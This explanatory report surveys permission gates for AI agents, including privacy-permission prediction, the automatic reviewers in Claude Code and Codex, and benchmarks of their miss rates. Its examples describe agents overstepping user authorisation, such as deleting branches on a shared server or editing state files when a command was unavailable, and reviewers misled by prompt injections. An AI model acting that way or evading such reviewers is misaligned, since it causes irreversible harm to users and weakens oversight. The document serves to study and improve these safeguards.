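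On October 2, Apple warned, without naming Muse, that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that users didn't fully understand. In mid-November, it released new controls in a test version of macOS 27.3. Users now see a warning that their Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app. The warning also lists what the app could do, such as read, change, delete and export all their data, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*.

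The user can now also grant narrower access. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* describes options to share only certain folders, let an agent control Mail but not Messages, or make an app ask every time. Narrower access probably matters more than the warning, because it limits the damage even if she agrees without reading.

The new controls leave existing permissions in place, so an agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it until the user takes it away. They could also create new fatigue. A menu bar indicator now shows when one app is controlling another, and Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that early testers were annoyed that they couldn't dismiss it. Requiring permission every time would interrupt them even more.

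Users can give consent without making a decision about privacy. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) found in *Position* that when a user gave one of Claude's replies a thumbs up or down, Anthropic could collect the conversation even if she had opted out of having her data used for training. Default settings can have a similar effect. In an example from *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent books a weekend trip, and four of its six actions run without the user's approval if the platform's defaults count as consent.

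The paper proposes that the agent ask the user about any action she hasn't explicitly allowed, and decline it if she can't answer. This prevents the platform from consenting for her, but an agent working overnight couldn't buy a ticket she hadn't already allowed it to buy. The agent would also ask a new user many questions, which could lead her to approve everything.

### Asking only about sensitive data

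An agent could ask users fewer questions by asking only about sensitive data. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 15 people in China who used agents that operate websites or other programs. Many didn't know what data the agents collected or where it went. Some assumed, without evidence, that the developers used it for training or stored it on their servers. A user who doesn't know what happens to her data can't judge whether to approve a request, however carefully she reads it.

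The PrivWeb tool runs a language model on the user's own computer to find private information on a web page before the agent uses it. It hides less sensitive items by default and shows an option to change this in a side panel, without interrupting the task. For highly sensitive items, it pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access.

In a test with 14 people, PrivWeb reduced users' perceived privacy risk without increasing their mental effort. But users can feel safer even when their actual risk hasn't fallen. PrivWeb's detector was 75.4% accurate on average, though it made no mistakes with addresses or health information in the tests. Users who expect to be asked about anything sensitive may stop looking for what the detector missed.

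*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* gives evidence that fewer approval requests can also help people notice leaks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. They first supplied real personal information, including some they didn't want the others to know. The agent asked for approval of every message, asked only when a second model detected something sensitive, or never asked.

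Participants whose agent asked only about sensitive messages were better at identifying leaks than those who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they made fewer decisions. This fits the decline in Anthropic's experiment, since people are more likely to pay attention to a question they rarely see. Asking only about sensitive messages works only if the detector is good, because when it misses a leak, the agent sends the message without asking.

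### Predicting what the user would choose

Whether a user would object to sharing data depends on the recipient as well as the data's sensitivity. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to predict each user's answer. This combines confidence thresholds with user-set privacy rules, because the software estimates the probability that the user would permit an action and asks her only when the estimate is uncertain.

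In one study, 203 people imagined training a personal assistant. For each request, such as a tax program asking for a social security number, they could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for this time only. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need. Participants shared such data 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and still shared it 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

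The prediction combines two methods. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, processes the user's past decisions along with her age group, education and attitudes to privacy. Collaborative filtering, which shops use to recommend products, finds other people who made similar choices and predicts that she will agree with them. The language model receives the most confident of these predictions and then gives an answer with a confidence score.

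| | Every request | Confidence of at least 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Share of requests the software decides | 100% | 25.9% |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 requests | 149 | about 15 |
| Questions per 1,000 requests | 0 | 741 |

The threshold avoids about nine in ten wrong decisions, but the user still has to answer almost three quarters of the requests. Without a threshold, the software would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had chosen "never share".

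About 69% of the answers in the test were "always share", so a program that approved everything would have been right about 69% of the time. With no record of a user's earlier choices, the predictions were 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than approving everything. With a record of the user's choices in one to four earlier tasks, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

The test also left out answers that applied only once. Only about 45% of participants' answers for data the task needed were "always" or "never", so the software never had to predict the most common kind of response. A correct system would ask a person who wants to decide each time, because she has no standing preference to predict.

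Accuracy also varied between people, from above 90% for about a third of users to an average of 70% for the fifth with the lowest accuracy. For one user, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was 49%. *PrivacySIM* (2026) examined the same answers and found few requests that nearly everyone allowed or refused, which suggests that one default for all users would work badly.

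Under the cost formula, if a question costs 50 cents and the user always answers correctly, predictions that are right 94.4% of the time would be accurate enough on average to replace the question for a disclosure that could cost her $5, but not for one that could cost her $500. A predicted permission could therefore help with film preferences but not with medical records. An explicit rule should still override the prediction in both cases.

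### Proposals that keep the user involved

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a similar division of work for website consent requests. The agent would make routine choices from a profile of the user, such as accepting analytics cookies on news sites for someone who doesn't mind them. It would pass unclear or high-risk cases to the user and explain what is uncertain and why it matters. The user could also review and override the agent's earlier decisions. If even the minimum consent seemed too risky, the agent would suggest a different site.

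Freiberger hasn't tested the proposal, and it raises legal questions. European data protection law requires consent to be "freely given" and "specific", and a choice made by software may not qualify. He therefore describes the agent as a tool that supports the user's decisions rather than as her legal representative. He leaves open who is responsible for its mistakes. Because the profile records what she wants to hide, he recommends keeping it on her own device.

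In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared six designs for handling permissions, each giving the user a different role. They tested the designs in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user, and no design was best in every case. The user's input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce her workload, but the results depended on whether she became tired of answering.

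A model can't always replace the user. In the paper's example, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and the message alone may not be enough to tell. A model trained on data from thousands of other users could estimate how often people share such details, but it couldn't determine from that data whether this user has a cousin with that name.

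### When a wrong prediction becomes a rule

A wrong prediction can cause one unwanted disclosure, but if the software saves it as a standing rule, the same mistake can happen many times. For example, a user might send her travel receipts to her employer's expense system, and the agent might predict that she would also send her therapist's invoices. If that prediction becomes a rule, the agent sends every later invoice to her employer without asking her.

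One design in *Janus* turned a single decision by the user into a broader rule. Yan reports that a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. Wrong predictions add to this risk, because the rule may not have suited even the original case.

Later predictions could then build on the error. Wu and colleagues expect accuracy to improve as users make more decisions, but only the user's real choices provide new information about what she wants. If the software adds its own predictions to her history, it will treat old guesses as evidence for new ones. Approvals given without reading cause a similar problem. After a week of reflexive clicking, the software would predict from her history that she is happy to share almost anything, and it would stop asking.

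The same records could also distort an execution threshold if a developer used them to label past cases, because every approved action would count as right. In Anthropic's experiment, that would have labelled 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as safe, and a gate calibrated on those labels would let similar commands run.

Confidence thresholds don't catch every error of this kind. Yan also built software in which a model sorts tools into categories, so that it can apply a user's rule about deletion, for example, to a tool the user has never heard of. With "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a banned category. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of other tools stopped needlessly from 4% to 7%. Most of the wrong classifications had high confidence, so the threshold didn't flag them.

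A safer design would use each prediction for one action only and create a lasting rule only when the user asks for one. The rule would name the data and the recipient, so that permission to send travel receipts to an employer didn't extend to therapy invoices. It could expire after a few months. The software could also show the user each disclosure made under the rule without asking her, so that she could find any mistakes and withdraw the permission.

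## Automatic reviewers that judge each action's risk

People often approve dangerous actions without noticing, so several makers of coding agents now let an automatic reviewer decide for the user, as in Claude Code's auto mode. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps, so it will affect more than programmers.

### How auto mode handles an action

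According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code takes each action through a fixed order of checks and stops at the first one that settles it.

1. Ordinary code applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule sends it to her, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run.
2. Code approves most actions that only read, and edits to files in the folder where the agent is working. Edits to certain protected files, such as Claude's own settings, still need review.
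3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. Auto mode resumes once she approves an action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second looks only at actions that the first would block, and reasons about each one before deciding. Neither stage gives a probability that a user could compare with a threshold, so the instruction to block when in doubt takes the place of a threshold.

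The reviewer must decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action helps with her task. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unneeded parallel versions of a program, and the agent started deleting branches on a shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

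When Claude Code runs in the background, there is no user to consult if the reviewer repeatedly blocks actions. In March 2026, Claude Code ended the run in that situation, but now it withholds the blocked action and lets Claude continue. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also gives an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions more chances to get one past the reviewer.

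### Which denials are fixed

A user can overrule some blocks by telling Claude what she wants, and others only by changing her settings.

| Type of block | Example | Can a message from the user clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Deny" rule, which code enforces | a tool she has banned | no |
| Hard denial by the reviewer | sending secrets to an outside service | no |
| Soft denial by the reviewer | overwriting a project's shared history | yes, if she names the exact action |
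| Built-in check on deletions | deleting her whole home folder | no, but in a terminal she gets a separate request to approve |

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user can add to the built-in list of hard denials or replace it. If she writes her own list and leaves out the entry that keeps the defaults, she loses the rule against leaking data. A company can set rules that its employees can't remove, but an employee's own exception can still cancel one of the company's soft denials, so a firm ban requires a "deny" rule. The limits of three and 20 blocks can't be changed.

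The user can also write what amounts to a privacy rule by describing in plain language which services she trusts, where her sensitive data is and who may receive it. One built-in rule resembles Nissenbaum's idea of an appropriate flow, since it blocks sensitive details in an outgoing message unless the user authorised those details for that recipient. But these rules depend on how a model interprets them.

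Rules that the user states in conversation are weaker still. If she writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer treats this as a reason to block deployment until she withdraws the instruction. But the reviewer relies on rereading the conversation at every check, so the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space.

Some companies have made auto mode stricter for consequential actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving car company, who ban commands that delete whole folders. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

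### Auto-review and OpenHands

Auto-review, the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, covers fewer actions than the one in auto mode. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*, the reviewer judges only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, most of which involve going beyond the sandbox's limits. A command that deletes files inside the project folder would therefore go to the reviewer in auto mode, but would normally run without review in Codex.

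*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions at OpenAI to illustrate how automatic review reduces interruptions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 actions. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

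Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer reviews the action again and may still deny it.

In OpenHands, an open-source system for building agents, the agent's model rates the risk of each action, and the user chooses which ratings require her confirmation. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes how the model labels each tool call's risk as low, medium, high or unknown. The user can require confirmation for every action, for none, or only for those at or above a chosen level, which is "high" by default. Under the default setting, the agent sends an email it has labelled "medium" without asking, but if the user has lowered the level to "medium", it asks her first.

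The drawback is that the model choosing the action also labels its risk. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, confirms that an OpenHands agent can rate its own actions. If the agent proposes deleting a folder because it wrongly believes that the folder contains only its own temporary files, it will probably label the deletion "low" for the same reason. A stricter user setting helps only if it also covers actions labeled "low".

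OpenHands warns that the model can be manipulated, and offers additional checkers that use ordinary code to look for dangerous patterns. The highest risk rating applies, so if the model rates an action "low" and a checker rates it "high", OpenHands asks the user about it. By default, it also asks if no checker can determine the risk.

### Tests by Anthropic and its contractors

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for auto mode on three sets of actions. Two sets came from its own employees: 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 52 "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. The third set was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

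| Reviewer | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are overeager. Adding the second stage then avoids about 810 false alarms and misses about one more harmful action. This is a good trade if a missed harmful action costs less than about 780 false alarms, or about $390 if each false alarm costs 50 cents.

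The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the automatic reviewer an improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but possibly a step back for those who review every action carefully.

Skipping all checks is dangerous. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents on tasks where the agent's surroundings contained misleading or malicious material. Turning on automatic approval, with no reviewer in the user's place, raised the share of successful attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%.

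Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged for review. It scored each from 0 to 10 for the harm done and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm grade of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

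These figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less dangerous work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions the software flagged in each mode. At hypothetical flagging rates of 1% for manual approval and 5% for auto mode, there would be about 6 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 12 with auto mode, the reverse of the published ranking. The grader may also have made mistakes.

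Anthropic commissioned two tests from outside firms. In one, which lasted two weeks, Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that auto mode had missed. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

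Anthropic had seen some of those attacks, so the separate results for a hidden set are more informative. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version missed 12% of this set too, the improved one missed about 8%. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot for developing its methods. Anthropic didn't report whether the changes caused more false alarms.

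Trajectory Labs tested auto mode against prompt injections, which are instructions from someone else in text that an agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each with three Claude models, and no attack succeeded. But without auto mode or any other added safeguard, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, which is less than one in 720. Because so few attacks succeeded without the reviewer, the test provides little evidence of how good the reviewer is.

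The evidence from the same test is clearer for Codex. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. However, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Later in August, Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed another researcher's attack that got a harmful program running in auto mode. In a few runs, Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked the command. Willison agreed with the researcher that an agent likely to face such attacks should run in a sandbox.

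### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from a test in April. The benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for maintenance work on software systems. Each request makes the user's goal clear but doesn't fully specify what the agent may change, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones.

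Only one set of whole numbers fits the percentages that Ji and colleagues report.

| | Sent to the reviewer | Never reviewed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| Unsafe actions that ran | 64 (70.3%) | 51 (100%) | 115 (81.0%) |
| Safe actions | 69 | 42 | 111 |
| Safe actions that auto mode blocked | 22 (31.9%) | 0 (0%) | 22 (19.8%) |

The unreviewed actions were edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic lets these run without review because programmers keep old versions of their files and can inspect or undo a change. Ji and colleagues found that an edit can have the same effect as a dangerous command. In one group of tasks, agents had to clear away leftover files. The usual command was sometimes unavailable, so agents edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions in this group. Old versions offer less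 protection here because other software may act on the edited file before the user looks at it.

Unreviewed edits account for 51 of the 115 misses but explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, because the reviewer also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did judge.

The choice of cases probably explains much of the rest. Anthropic used 52 actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so a person had found each of them objectionable. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that made it hard to tell how much the user had permitted. Anthropic's own analysis suggests that the reviewer does worst on such cases. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change to a program hasn't given permission to overwrite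 its history.

Safe actions are also harder to judge in these cases. Most ordinary tool calls are plainly harmless, which helps explain why Anthropic found a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. AmPermBench's safe actions are closer to the limit of what the user permitted, and the reviewer blocked almost a third of those it checked.

The share of attacks a reviewer stops also depends on whether minor damage counts as harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, Auto-review stopped 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or send data out. The rate fell to 90.2% when they added attacks that deleted or altered data. They explain that the reviewer allowed these mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

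Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload from Anthropic's and doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding. A user who gives precise instructions should expect fewer misses than one who writes "tidy this up". Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although questions would help most when a request is vague. The reviewer has changed since April, and Ji and colleagues haven't published a repeat of their test on the current version.

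### Who can influence the reviewer

A reviewer can make the wrong decision because its information is wrong. The agent might describe a deletion as harmless because it has misunderstood the task. A web page or email can contain false claims about what the user has approved. The risk label may also come from someone with a reason to understate the risk, such as the developer of a tool.

Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the reviewer. Anthropic found that including them made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. A stricter version gave the reviewer only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked things users had clearly requested, so Anthropic added the user's messages back.

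Withholding information also limits what the reviewer can check. If the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. Auto-review instead shows its reviewer tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's private reasoning. This lets the reviewer check more facts, but it also exposes the reviewer to outside text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

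Auto mode's reviewer is still open to some outside influence because it reads the standing instructions stored with a project, which a stranger may have written. However, it ignores any reviewer settings in the project folder, so a downloaded project can't supply its own exceptions. A separate detector scans tool results for planted instructions and warns Claude about them.

### Taking risk from the action itself

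A gate can start from a fixed severity for each type of action, as CASEL does, so that the agent can't lower the rating by describing its action more favourably. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a table in which reading a file starts at "none" and using a password or other credential starts at "medium". Other rules check for dangerous details in the action, and the gate uses the highest severity that any of them assigns.

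A fixed table can't distinguish an email to the user's accountant from one to a stranger. It also depends on someone filling it in correctly. Codex uses labels on outside tools to help decide which calls need approval. If a tool's developer writes those labels, a false one could keep an action from being reviewed, just as false P3P codes got cookies past Internet Explorer.

For a disclosure, the gate must also check the data's actual destination. Before Claude uploads code, Anthropic's software now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. An upload that is routine for a team's private repository can be a leak if it goes to a public one. Auto mode treats a destination as trusted only if it was set up when the session began or the user has added it to her settings, so the agent can't create a trusted destination itself.

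The text of an action doesn't always show the harm it will do. A standard command for cleaning up a project runs whatever cleanup instructions the project contains, so the same command may delete temporary files in one folder and the whole program in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, and paired each with a safe task that has the same request and command.

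With Anthropic's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no reviewer. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the tasks' safe counterparts. On another benchmark of 682 tasks, the harm rate was 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without a reviewer. The tested setup differed somewhat from the product Anthropic sells, because the agent ran on a Chinese model and the reviewer on one from OpenAI. The version with no reviewer also used different software to run the agent.

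Wu and colleagues propose a gate called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox with no network access before approving it. Caper records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to send data. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

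They also gave the same reviewing model other kinds of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A reviewer that couldn't see the effects of actions prevented harm largely by treating everything as risky. Predictions of those effects did not reduce this tendency, but observations let the reviewer distinguish dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. In Claude Code, replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper cut harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and reviewing model.

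Even when the effects of an agent's actions are visible, something other than the agent still needs to judge them. Another system, YoloFS, showed the agent what each command had changed and relied on it to undo any damage. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 35.3% of all the runs ended in harm.

A hostile tool could run harmlessly in the sandbox and do damage later, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper. The method also works only for effects that a sandbox can contain, so a gate would have to hold an email until the reviewer had approved its contents and recipient.
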